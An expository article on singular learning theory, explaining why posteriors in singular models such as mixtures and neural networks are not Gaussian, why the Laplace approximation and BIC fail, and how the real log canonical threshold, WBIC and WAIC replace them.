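# Non-Gaussian posteriors in singular models and the failure of the Laplace approximation

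## The normal approximation and the models in which it fails

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a probability distribution over a model's unknown parameters, the prior, and updates it with data to obtain the posterior. As observations accumulate, the posterior in most textbook models approaches a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred near the best parameter, and it narrows at a known rate. Several standard tools rely on this, including the Laplace approximation, which replaces a difficult integral with a Gaussian one, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores competing models by their fit and their number of parameters.

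Many commonly used models do not meet the conditions for this behaviour. In a neural network or a mixture of normal distributions, different parameter values can produce exactly the same predictions, and the posterior may then stay shaped like a ridge, a cross or several separate peaks no matter how much data is collected. Statisticians call these models singular. Starting in the late 1990s, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to develop a theory of these models, called singular learning theory.

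The model has probability density p(x|w), where the parameter w has d coordinates and prior density φ(w). The data are n independent observations X₁, …, Xₙ from the true distribution q(x). The loss Lₙ(w) is minus the average log-likelihood, −(1/n) Σ log p(Xᵢ|w). By Bayes' rule, the posterior density is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)). The integral of that expression over all w is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the evidence, so a lower F means a better model.

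The Kullback–Leibler divergence, K(w) = ∫ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x|w)] dx, measures how far the model with parameter w lies from the truth. It is zero where the model is exactly right and positive elsewhere. The Fisher information matrix I(w) measures how sharply the model's predictions change with each direction in parameter space; its entry for coordinates i and j is the average over the data of ∂log p/∂wᵢ times ∂log p/∂wⱼ. *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) contains a short proof of how the two are related. If w₀ is an exactly correct parameter, then for a small step h

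K(w₀ + h) = ½ hᵀ I(w₀) h + terms smaller than |h|²,

and this holds even when the matrix has no inverse. The Fisher matrix is therefore the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of K at w₀. A direction that the matrix sends to zero is one in which K has no quadratic part at all.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the precise form of the claim that posteriors become normal. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, sets out the conditions for a correct model:

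- A single parameter w*, in an open parameter space, maximises the expected log-likelihood.
- The Fisher information matrix is finite and positive definite near w*.
- The log-likelihood is locally asymptotically normal. Within distances of order 1/√n from w*, it differs from a quadratic function with an invertible matrix by an amount that vanishes as n grows.
- The prior density is continuous near w*, and positive there.

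Under these conditions the posterior of √n(w − w*) converges in total variation to a normal distribution with covariance I(w*)⁻¹, which means that the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event goes to zero. The centre of the normal distribution varies randomly across datasets, also with covariance I(w*)⁻¹. Because the two covariances match, a 95% Bayesian credible region covers the true parameter in about 95% of repeated datasets. Simulations in *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) suggest that the approximation becomes reasonably accurate at sample sizes of several hundred to several thousand.

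The posterior can become normal even when q lies outside the model. In the versions of the theorem that Bochkina describes for this case, it becomes normal around the closest parameter, but its covariance is no longer the one needed for valid error bars. Every version she covers for smooth models of this kind, however, involves the inverse of an information matrix.

### From the Laplace approximation to BIC

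The same inverse enters the standard estimate of the free energy, F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw. The derivation takes five steps.

1. Let ŵ be the best-fitting parameter, and keep only the part of the integral near it. This needs a single best parameter, since any others would contribute as much.
2. Expand the exponent around ŵ. The first derivatives vanish at a minimum, which leaves nLₙ(ŵ) + (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) plus higher terms, where H is the Hessian of Lₙ at ŵ. *This step needs an invertible H.* With every eigenvalue positive, only points within about n^(−1/2) of ŵ matter, and there the cubic terms are of order n × n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2), small enough to drop. In a direction with eigenvalue zero, the terms marked for dropping are the only ones left.
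3. Replace φ(w) by the constant φ(ŵ). *This needs an invertible H too*, because the prior is nearly constant only over a region that shrinks in every direction.
4. Evaluate the Gaussian integral, which equals (2π/n)^(d/2) (det H)^(−1/2). *Here the need is plainest.* The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and a single zero makes the expression infinite.
5. Take minus the logarithm. The result is F ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(ŵ).

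The last three terms stay bounded as n grows, provided det H stays away from zero. Gideon Schwarz's 1978 criterion, BIC, drops them and keeps nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n. The second term is a penalty that arises because the posterior narrows to a width of order n^(−1/2) in each of d directions, and each narrowing adds ½ log n.

For a network with millions of weights, (d/2) log n is so large that BIC would almost never favour such a model. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, call this argument a serious mathematical error because steps 2 to 5 do not apply to networks. They also tested the Laplace approximation on small regression networks, holding the early layers fixed and inferring the rest. Its predictions had errors at least ten times those of the other schemes they compared. This suggests that singularity harms the approximation but does not settle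 the matter. The result seems to include a version restricted to the last layer, where they had expected the approximation to be sound, so something besides singularity probably contributed to the errors.

### Regular and singular models

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular for a true distribution if exactly one parameter is optimal and the Hessian of K at that parameter is positive definite, and singular otherwise. The definition depends on the true distribution as well as the model, so the same family can be regular for one true distribution and singular for another.

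A model can be singular even when its optimum is unique. An example is the normal distribution with variance 1 and mean w³, when the true mean is 0. Only w = 0 gives the true distribution, but K(w) = w⁶/2 has no quadratic term. The posterior's width shrinks as n^(−1/6), slower than the usual n^(−1/2). In the rescaled parameter s = n^(1/6)w, its shape is that of exp(−(s³ − z)²/2), where z is √n times the sample mean, and this is not normal for any value of z. More often, singular models are also redundant, meaning that different parameter values give the same distribution.

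This happens in mixture models, for example. Suppose a fraction a of a population follows a normal distribution with mean b and the rest a normal distribution with mean 0, both with variance 1. If the true distribution is a single normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the model matches it whenever a = 0, because the group with mean b is empty, or b = 0, because the two groups have the same distribution. The optimal parameters therefore form two lines that meet at a = b = 0.

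In neural networks the redundancy has several sources. In *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) use the example of a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = γ + δσ(α + βx), where σ is the logistic function. This network gives the constant function ½ when α = β = γ = 0 and δ = 1, and also when γ = ½ and δ = 0, whatever the values of α and β. Whenever β = 0, the derivatives of f with respect to γ and δ are both constants, so the effects of the two parameters cannot be distinguished from the data and the Fisher matrix has no inverse. In larger networks, swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged. So does doubling the incoming weights of a ReLU unit, which outputs max(x, 0), and halving its outgoing ones. Murfet and colleagues find that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate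 at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

The redundancy is also useful. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that the best-fitting network always captures part of any real relationship between input and outcome. By contrast, smooth models that meet the paper's identifiability conditions fit some such relationships best with a constant. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, classes almost all models that extract hidden structure as singular, including matrix factorisations, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models.

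A singular point can also distort the posterior when the true parameter is only near it. The web page *Regular and Singular Models* reproduces figures from one of Watanabe's textbooks, with twelve simulated datasets at each sample size. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, the posterior is round by n = 50. For the mixture above with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, it is still stretched at n = 1,000, and its shape varies between datasets. The page says this is because the posterior never becomes normal. That is wrong in this case, because with b = 0.3 the optimum is unique and the Fisher matrix is invertible, so the theorem does apply once n is large enough. Convergence is slow because a and b are hard to tell apart. The mean of the data determines ab, but separating a from b also requires ab², which appears only as extra variance. Here ab² is 0.045, and at n = 1,000 the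 standard error of its estimate is about the same size.

### The product model

A normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ab is a simpler model that has the same crossing lines and allows exact calculation. *HNPE* (Rodrigues, Moreau and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of this form for a radiation sensor, where one factor is the intensity of the source and the other is the inverse square of its distance. A weak source nearby and a strong one far away can give the same reading. With uniform priors from 0 to 1, little noise and a positive reading x₀, the posterior is a curved ridge along ab = x₀, and the marginal density of a is proportional to 1/a between x₀ and 1.

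When the true mean is 0, the ridge becomes a cross formed by the lines a = 0 and b = 0, where K = a²b²/2 is zero. Let the prior be uniform on the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. The gradient of the mean is (b, a), so the Fisher matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). On either line, away from the crossing, only one entry is nonzero and the rank is 1. At the crossing, every entry is zero and the rank is 0. The determinant is therefore zero at every optimal parameter, and Laplace's formula is undefined there because it divides by the determinant's square root.

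The posterior density is proportional to exp(−n(ab − x̄)²/2) on the square, where x̄ is the sample mean, which is of order n^(−1/2) and can be written as z/√n. Integrating over b gives the density of a alone, up to a constant. If |a| is much larger than n^(−1/2), the Gaussian bump in b has width 1/(√n|a|) and fits inside the square, so the integral is about √(2π)/(√n|a|). If |a| is much smaller, the exponential barely changes with b, so the integral is close to 2 exp(−z²/2). The density of a therefore grows like 1/|a| as a approaches zero, then flattens once |a| is about n^(−1/2). After normalisation, it is roughly 1/(|a| log n) outside the flat region.

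Such a density assigns equal probability to each order of magnitude. With a million observations and a sample mean of exactly zero, about 10% of the posterior lies within 0.001 of a = 0 and about 31% lies beyond 0.1. In a regular model, nearly all of the posterior would lie within a few thousandths of zero.

The usual rescaling by √n therefore gives no normal limit. Any fixed bounded interval for √n·a holds a share of the posterior of order 1/log n, which goes to zero, and the rest escapes to infinity. If we rescale by nˢ instead, with s between 0 and ½, a share of 1 − 2s concentrates at zero and the rest escapes to infinity. Without rescaling, the posterior does concentrate at the crossing point, but only at a logarithmic rate.

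The product u = ab behaves much better. Under the uniform prior it has density ½ log(1/|u|). Multiplying by the likelihood and setting t = √n·u gives a posterior density for t proportional to

(1 − 2 log|t| / log n) · exp(−(t − z)²/2).

The first factor tends to 1, so t approaches a normal distribution with mean z and variance 1, the same limit the theorem would give if u were the only parameter. The correction is of order 1/log n, which shrinks far more slowly than the usual 1/√n. It comes from the prior, which is flat in a and b, but its density in u is infinite at u = 0, where the theorem assumes the density is continuous.

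The normal approximation can fail for a model's parameters and still hold for some quantities the model predicts. Mihailescu, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) give examples from quantum sensing in *Metrological symmetries in singular quantum multi-parameter estimation*. They plot the posterior for two parameters of a small magnetic system after 100, 300 and 1,000 measurements, and it concentrates along a line instead of at a point. In their examples, the combination of parameters that stays constant along such a line has a posterior that tends to a Gaussian.

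### Flat directions and worse points

Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, studies a singular model whose posterior is exactly Gaussian at every sample size. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) describes the posterior of strictly singular models as "decidedly not Gaussian". Rao's model is a counterexample if "strictly singular" means "not regular", as it does for Murfet and colleagues.

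The model is a linear regression, y = xᵀBθ + noise, with known noise variance, a fixed matrix B and a Gaussian prior on the d coordinates of θ. If B has rank r below d, then d − r directions of θ have no effect on the predictions. The log-likelihood and the log-prior are both quadratic, so the posterior is normal. As the sample size n grows, the posterior narrows in r directions and keeps the width of the prior in the other d − r. The Laplace approximation is exact, provided the Hessian includes the prior's curvature. BIC adds the assumption that all d eigenvalues of that Hessian grow in proportion to n. Only r of them do, so its penalty is too large by ((d − r)/2) log n.

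Rao checked this against the exact evidence for d = 6, fitting the error in the log evidence as a straight line in log n. One representative run gave these slopes:

| Rank r | Predicted slope of BIC's error | Measured slope | Measured slope with r/2 in place of d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
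| 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Rao's Proposition 3 gives the error the opposite sign. This is evidently a slip, because the expansions in its proof and the measured slopes both show that BIC's approximation to the log evidence is too low. In practice, adding a column to B that combines existing columns doesn't change the possible predictions, but BIC still penalizes the model by another ½ log n.

Counting r instead of d fixes the approximation here, but no such count works for the product model. On the lines away from the crossing, K is curved in one direction and flat in the other, much as in Rao's regression. At the crossing, where the posterior concentrates, K has no curvature because a²b²/2 is of fourth order. The mixture also has no curvature where its two lines meet. For such points, Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 with the real log canonical threshold λ. Measures of flatness that rely on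 the Hessian have the same problem at these points.

### Removing the redundancy

When the redundancy has a known form, an analyst can sometimes rewrite the model to remove it. *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* (Bryutkin, Levine and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear dynamical systems, which model how a hidden state evolves and produces measurements. The standard approach is to infer every entry of the system's matrices. But any invertible change of coordinates for the hidden state leaves the distribution of the measurements unchanged, so infinitely many parameter values describe the same system. The paper shows that, with this parameterization, the Fisher matrix is singular and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem fails.

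Their remedy is a canonical form, which keeps one representative from each family. For one input, one output and a two-dimensional state, this reduces the number of free matrix entries from nine to five. With known noise levels, sufficiently varied inputs and a state of the right dimension, the theorem holds again. In a simulated series of 400 time steps, the canonical posterior had one peak and looked roughly normal, while the standard one had several peaks. In a separate experiment with 50 time steps, the posterior mean of the standard parameters fell between the peaks and predicted a nearly constant output, far from the true one. Sampling was also more efficient in the canonical form, by a factor of nearly a thousand for the longest series.

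The remedy depends on the condition on the state's dimension, because the Fisher matrix is singular even in canonical form if the model has more hidden dimensions than the true system. Mixtures have a similar limit. Ordering the components by their means removes the duplicates that come from relabelling, but if the model has one component too many, the extra one can still shrink to zero weight or merge with a neighbour.

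## The real log canonical threshold and the volume of good parameters

The marginal likelihood depends on how much prior probability lies on parameters that predict almost as well as the best one. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the set where K(w) ≤ ε. In a regular model with d parameters, K is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so for small ε this set is close to an ellipsoid with a radius of order √ε. V(ε) therefore shrinks like ε^(d/2), and this exponent is the d/2 that appears in BIC.

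In a singular model the set of good parameters is larger, and V(ε) usually shrinks more slowly. The general law, which Watanabe derives in his 2022 review, is that for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the real log canonical threshold, or learning coefficient, and the integer m is its multiplicity. In Rao's regression, where only r directions affect the predictions, λ is r/2.

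For the product model, K = a²b²/2, so K ≤ ε means |ab| ≤ δ, with δ = √(2ε). Under the uniform prior on the square, this has probability δ(1 + log 1/δ), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, compared with λ = 1 and m = 1 for a regular model with two parameters. At ε = 0.000001, the good set holds about 1.07% of the prior, compared with 0.00016% for a regular model on the same square with K = (a² + b²)/2.

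### The zeta function

For most models nobody can calculate V(ε) directly, and Watanabe works instead with the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

The integral converges when the real part of z is positive. The function then extends to the whole complex plane, apart from isolated points, called poles, where it becomes infinite. The poles are related to the volume through the prior density of t, the value of K. This density behaves like t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) near zero, and integrating t^z against it from 0 to 1 gives a constant times 1/(z + λ)^m, so the largest pole of ζ is at −λ and has order m. For the product model, ζ(z) = 2^(−z)/(2z + 1)², which has a pole of order 2 at −1/2. Some papers use K^(−z) instead, which makes λ the smallest positive pole.

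### Resolution of singularities

The integral for ζ is easy to compute when K is a product of powers of the coordinates. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable change of coordinates always puts an analytic function (one that equals its power series near each point) into this form. Calculating λ then takes four steps.

1. Find new coordinates u and a map w = g(u) for which K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), or u^(2k) for short. This usually takes several overlapping coordinate patches, called charts, each with its own exponents.
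2. Convert the prior volume. Changing variables multiplies it by the Jacobian determinant of g, and φ(w)dw becomes b(u)|u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)| du, where b is positive.
3. Integrate one coordinate at a time. The integral of u^(2kz+h) from 0 to 1 is 1/(2kz + h + 1), which has a pole at z = −(h + 1)/(2k).
4. Take the pole closest to zero. λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and charts, and m is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart that tie for it. A coordinate with k_j = 0 gives no pole.

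In the product model, K is already a product of powers. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so λ = 1/2, and m = 2 because both coordinates attain this value. The model with mean w³ has k = 3 and h = 0, so λ = 1/6.

The usual tool for step 1 is the blow-up, which replaces a point by the set of directions through it. The web page *Illustrating Watanabe’s Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* applies one to the mixture with weight a and mean b, where K ≈ a²b²/2. Setting a = u₁ and b = u₁u₂ gives K ≈ u₁⁴u₂²/2 with volume factor |u₁|. The candidates for λ are (1 + 1)/4 and (0 + 1)/2, so again λ = 1/2 and m = 2, because every resolution gives the same λ and m. The blow-up isn't needed here, although the page calls it strictly necessary, because the exact K of this mixture is already a²b² times a positive function.

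Watanabe's 2012 paper works through a case that does need new coordinates, a small network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Up to constants, this is the K of a network whose output is (ab + c)x + ab²x² when the true output is zero and the inputs are symmetric about zero. The optimal parameters have c = 0 and either a = 0 or b = 0, which makes a cross in three-dimensional space. Four charts cover it:

| Chart | Original parameters in new coordinates | K, up to a positive factor | Volume factor, up to sign | Candidates for λ |
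|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = a₁c₁, b = b₁, c = c₁ | c₁² | c₁ | 1 |
| 2 | a = a₂, b = b₂c₂, c = a₂(1 − b₂)c₂ | a₂²c₂² | a₂c₂ | 1, 1 |
| 3 | a = a₃, b = b₃, c = a₃b₃(b₃c₃ − 1) | a₃²b₃⁴ | a₃b₃² | 1, 3/4 |
| 4 | a = a₄, b = b₄c₄, c = a₄b₄c₄(c₄ − 1) | a₄²b₄²c₄⁴ | a₄b₄c₄² | 1, 1, 3/4 |

The smallest candidate is 3/4 and no chart has a tie for it, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1, against d/2 = 3/2. (The paper prints the volume factor of chart 4 as the square of a₄b₄c₄, a slip that does not change λ.)

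A quicker way to the same answer is to replace c by c′ = ab + c, which turns K into c′² + a²b⁴. When K is a sum of functions of separate parameters, their thresholds add, and when it is a product of such functions, its threshold is the smallest of theirs. Here c′² contributes 1/2 and a²b⁴ contributes 1/4. Lin (2010) gives another shortcut in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. Any analytic function that stays between two positive multiples of K has the same λ and m as K, so a sum of squared polynomials can often replace a complicated K.

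### What changes λ

Watanabe (1999) proved in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* that λ is at most d/2 and m is at most d if the prior is positive at an optimal parameter inside the parameter set. Analytic changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged because the Jacobian compensates for the stretching of the space. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) recalls this invariance for interior points.

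The prior can change λ. Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, vanishes at singularities and makes λ at least d/2. In the model with mean w³, this prior is proportional to w², so h = 2 and λ rises from 1/6 to 3/6, the value for a regular model.

The boundary of the parameter set can also change the threshold. Lin computes the threshold of the function xy² near the origin and finds 2/3 when the parameters are restricted to 0 ≤ x ≤ y, but 1/2 when they are restricted to 0 ≤ y ≤ x. This matters in model selection because a simpler model often lies on the boundary of a more complex one.

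### Free energy and prediction error

Watanabe's main theorem describes the free energy of singular and regular models with one formula:

F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ,

where w₀ is an optimal parameter and Rₙ is a random term that converges in distribution, and so stays bounded in probability. A rough argument explains the form. Without the sampling noise, the evidence relative to w₀ is the prior average of exp(−nK(w)). Parameters with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing, and those with K below 1/n contribute nearly their full prior weight. The average is therefore about V(1/n), or n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) up to a constant, and minus its logarithm gives the two middle terms. With λ = d/2 and m = 1 they reduce to BIC's penalty.

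The same λ determines the leading term of the expected error in Bayesian prediction, which averages the model over the posterior. This generalization error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the averaged model, and its expected value is λ/n plus smaller terms when the model contains the truth. For the product model, λ/n is 1/(2n), half the error of a regular model with two parameters. The error is linked to the free energy F because the expected loss on the next observation equals the expected increase in F from n to n + 1 observations, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n.

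This low error comes from averaging over the posterior. A single best-fitting parameter gives a higher error in many singular models, because it is whichever of the many optimal parameters best matches the noise.

### What replaces the normal limit

In the original parameters the noise has no sensible limit on the set K = 0, since the natural way to standardise it there gives 0/0. The new coordinates remove this problem. Let Kₙ(w) = Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀). In each chart

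Kₙ(g(u)) = u^(2k) − u^k ξₙ(u)/√n,

where ξₙ converges to a Gaussian process ξ, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. With t = nu^(2k) and nonnegative coordinates, the limiting posterior density is proportional to

t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ(u))

with respect to dt and a fixed measure on the part of the resolved zero set that attains λ and m. The limit is thus a functional of a Gaussian process, and its shape varies from dataset to dataset.

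In the product model, the part that attains λ and m is just the crossing point, so the process reduces to one normal variable, √2·z. Converting t back to √n·ab recovers the normal limit for the product. In the three-parameter network, ξ varies with the coordinate c₃ of chart 3, so noise in the data determines which values of c₃ get more posterior mass.

### The assumptions

The theorem needs several conditions, some of which exclude common models.

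- The log-likelihood ratio between w₀ and w is an analytic function of w, with finite moments up to at least the sixth. ReLU networks don't satisfy this as stated, because max(x, 0) has a corner. Some have been within reach of separate calculations.
- The parameter set is compact, meaning closed and bounded, with a boundary that analytic inequalities describe. This rules out models in which K approaches zero as the weights grow without limit.
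- The prior is a nonnegative analytic function times a smooth positive one.
- All optimal parameters give the same distribution, and near them the expected squared log-likelihood ratio is at most a constant times K. This is the variance condition.

The variance condition holds whenever the model contains the true distribution or is regular for it. The condition can fail when the model is singular and doesn't contain the true distribution. Suppose a model restricts the mean of a two-dimensional normal distribution to a circle, and the true mean is the centre. Every point on the circle has the same expected loss, but over n observations their total losses differ by random amounts of order √n. These differences are much larger than λ log n, so the formula above no longer describes the free energy.

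### A numerical check

In the product model with a sample mean of exactly 0, the marginal likelihood relative to the truth is the integral of ½ log(1/|u|) exp(−nu²/2) over u from −1 to 1. For large n this is about

√(π/2n) · (½ log n + 0.635).

Minus its logarithm is the penalty that the model pays for its two parameters:

| n | Penalty | ½ log n − log log n | ½ log n | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
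| 1,000 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 3.45 | 6.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 6.91 | 13.82 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 7.74 | 7.33 | 10.36 | 20.72 |

At a million observations, BIC understates the evidence for this model by a factor of about 9,500. The multiplicity also matters, since λ log n alone exceeds the penalty by more than 2. The gap between the penalty and the theorem's two terms tends to 0.47, but it is still only 0.41 at a billion observations because the corrections shrink slowly, like 1/log n. If the sample mean is z/√n instead of 0, the penalty falls by about z²/2, and this drop is the random part of Rₙ.

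### From the first proofs to exact values

Watanabe published the expansion in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999), where he proved it with Sato's b-function, a polynomial whose roots restrict where the poles of ζ can lie. His NIPS paper that year showed that resolution of singularities gives an algorithm for λ and m. KAKEN's *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* on his grant added the link between prediction accuracy and the volume of parameters with small K. A longer treatment followed in *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001). These early results concerned the average free energy. His 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, described how the free energy varies randomly from one dataset to another, and a 2010 paper extended the result to some cases where the true distribution lies outside the model.

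Computing λ can be impractical even when an algorithm exists in principle, and *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) describes finding it as a challenging task. Mathematicians have usually had to treat one family of models at a time. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, lists exact values for reduced-rank regression, deep linear networks and some three-layer networks, including results for ReLU. The problem is now much easier when K is a polynomial in two variables, because *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the threshold of any such polynomial with rational coefficients at a given point, in a number of steps quadratic in the polynomial's degree.

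For larger networks, Kurumadani proves upper bounds on λ. One example is a tanh network with one input, one output and 100 hidden units, where the true function is zero. Expanding tanh in powers of the input gives one coefficient for each odd power, and K is small only if these coefficients are small. The bound is half the number of odd powers that can be added, starting from 1, before the sum exceeds the number of input weights, 100. The first ten, 1 + 3 + … + 19, add up to exactly 100, so λ is at most 10/2 = 5. This equals the known exact value, whereas d/2 is 100.

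The bound is not always tight. For a linear network with s inputs, s hidden units and s outputs, the bound is s²/2 when the true output is zero, while the exact value for even s is 3s²/8.

In *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, Watanabe (2026) uses a bound of this type to compare two ways of training a wide tanh network on a zero target. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, fixing the input weights at random values leaves a regular model with λ = 500,000. Training all 2,000,000 weights makes the model singular, and the paper gives an upper bound of 13,737 for its λ.

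That figure comes from a simplified formula for the limit in which the number of hidden units grows while the number of inputs stays fixed. A network with 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden units is far from this limit, and the paper's unsimplified bound gives 170,000 for it. Kurumadani's rule gives the same value, because 10,000 items that count 1 each and 330,000 that count 3 each add up to the allowed total of 1,000,000, and half the number of items is 170,000. Training all the weights still lowers λ, but the bounds guarantee a factor of about 3 here, not 36.

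### The finite-data objection

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT stands for singular learning theory) that real networks may be far from the regime the theorem covers. He accepts that the theorem is correct for a fixed network as n goes to infinity. But real networks have many parameters, and the amount of data needed to guarantee the result could, in the worst case, be exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

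He also argues that the singularities must be exact. If the architecture and the true function are slightly mismatched, the Hessian at the optimum can be positive definite except in directions the architecture makes redundant. The limiting λ then reflects that nearly regular optimum, even if the loss looks highly singular at realistic sample sizes.

Vaintrob's first example is networks that learn modular addition. He cites a theory in which the weights of each neuron behave like independent draws from a common distribution. Its predictions match experiments, and the leading term of the free energy depends on an integral over that distribution rather than on a singularity. His second example is the factorisation of a weight matrix into two smaller ones. Singular learning theory gives a clear prediction if some singular values, which measure the matrix's strength in different directions, are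 exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. But in trained networks most of them fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5) for the i-th largest. Vaintrob reports that setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though the essay omits the calculation.

An approximate singularity can control the posterior over a long range of sample sizes. For example, a normal model with mean w³ + 0.01w and true mean 0 is regular, with λ = 1/2. But the cubic term is larger than the linear term when |w| is above 0.1, and K at w = 0.1 is only 0.000002. So until n approaches 500,000, the volume of good parameters follows the singular law, with exponent 1/6, much more closely than the regular one.

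The mixture with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 behaves similarly in a simulation on the *Illustrating* page. In a single dataset of 100 observations, the posterior variances of the log-likelihood, summed over the data, came to 0.73. In the limit this sum is 2 for a regular model with two parameters and 1 at the crossing. (The page compares it with 1 and 0.5, which are the values of λ.)

Watanabe's theory of learning also covers the case where the true distribution is outside the model. According to the KAKEN report, he proved that the posterior then moves between singularities as n grows, and that this can make predictions much more accurate than a regular model's. A region with a slightly worse fit can hold most of the posterior as long as n times its extra loss is smaller than the reduction in λ log n from its smaller λ.

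These replies work best when small and large effects are well separated, as in the cubic example. Vaintrob's matrices lack this separation, so his example stands. Watanabe's 2026 result for wide networks doesn't refute it either, because the result assumes far more observations than hidden units. Vaintrob grants that worst-case bounds are often too pessimistic and that some systems probably fit the theory. He also values the experiments done under the theory's name, because the quantities they measure, such as free energy and its response to temperature, are meaningful whether or not a singularity determines them.

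## Comparing models with WBIC and WAIC

The free-energy formula is hard to apply to real data because λ depends on the true distribution, which the analyst doesn't know. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, demonstrate this with a mixture of two normal distributions of variance 1, in which the weight and both means are unknown. They simulated datasets of 50 to 100 observations and measured how fast the log evidence, relative to the log-likelihood of the truth, fell as log n grew. The rate was 1.49 for data from two components, where the theoretical λ is 3/2, and 0.81 for data from a single normal distribution, where it is 3/4. The penalty needed to choose the number of components therefore depends on the true number of components.

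Watanabe devised two criteria that avoid this problem by using posterior samples. WBIC, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, estimates the free energy F. WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, estimates the prediction loss, which is the expected loss on a new observation when the prediction averages over the posterior.

The free energy adds up the losses on all n observations in turn, so it measures how well a model and its prior account for the whole dataset, while the prediction loss concerns only the next observation. Minimising one can therefore lead to a different model or prior than minimising the other. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) shows that when an analyst tunes a prior through an adjustable constant, the constant that minimises WAIC converges to the one that minimises the average prediction loss,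 but the constant that maximises the evidence does not.

### WBIC and the tempered posterior

The tempered posterior has density proportional to φ(w) exp(−βnLₙ(w)). The number β is the inverse temperature: β = 0 gives the prior, β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and values in between weaken the influence of the data. With E_β for the average over this distribution, the definition is

WBIC = E_β[nLₙ(w)], with β = 1/log n.

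To compute it, an analyst does the following for each candidate model.

1. Set β = 1/log n, which is about 0.16 for 500 observations.
2. Draw parameters from the tempered posterior with a Markov chain, a random walk that visits parameters in proportion to their density.
3. Average nLₙ(w) over the draws. The model with the lowest average wins.

To see why one temperature is enough, let F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−βnLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw. This function is zero at β = 0, equals the free energy at β = 1, and has derivative E_β[nLₙ], so the free energy is the integral of E_β[nLₙ] over β from 0 to 1. Thermodynamic integration, an older method from physics, evaluates this integral by sampling at many temperatures. But E_β[nLₙ] decreases as β rises, because its derivative is minus the variance of nLₙ, so it equals the free energy at exactly one point, β*. Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015), in *Investigation of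 the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, prove that the tempered posterior at β* is equally far from the prior and the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The volume law explains why β* is close to 1/log n. When m = 1, the prior density of K behaves like K^(λ−1) near zero. Multiplying by exp(−βnK) gives a gamma distribution for K with mean λ/(βn), so E_β[nLₙ] is about nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β. This matches the leading terms of the free energy when 1/β = log n. Watanabe proves that β* log n tends to 1 in probability, and that

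WBIC = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n + Uₙ √(λ log n / 2) + a bounded term,

under the same assumptions as the free-energy theorem. Uₙ is random with mean zero and approaches a normal distribution, and its variance is below 1 if the model contains the truth.

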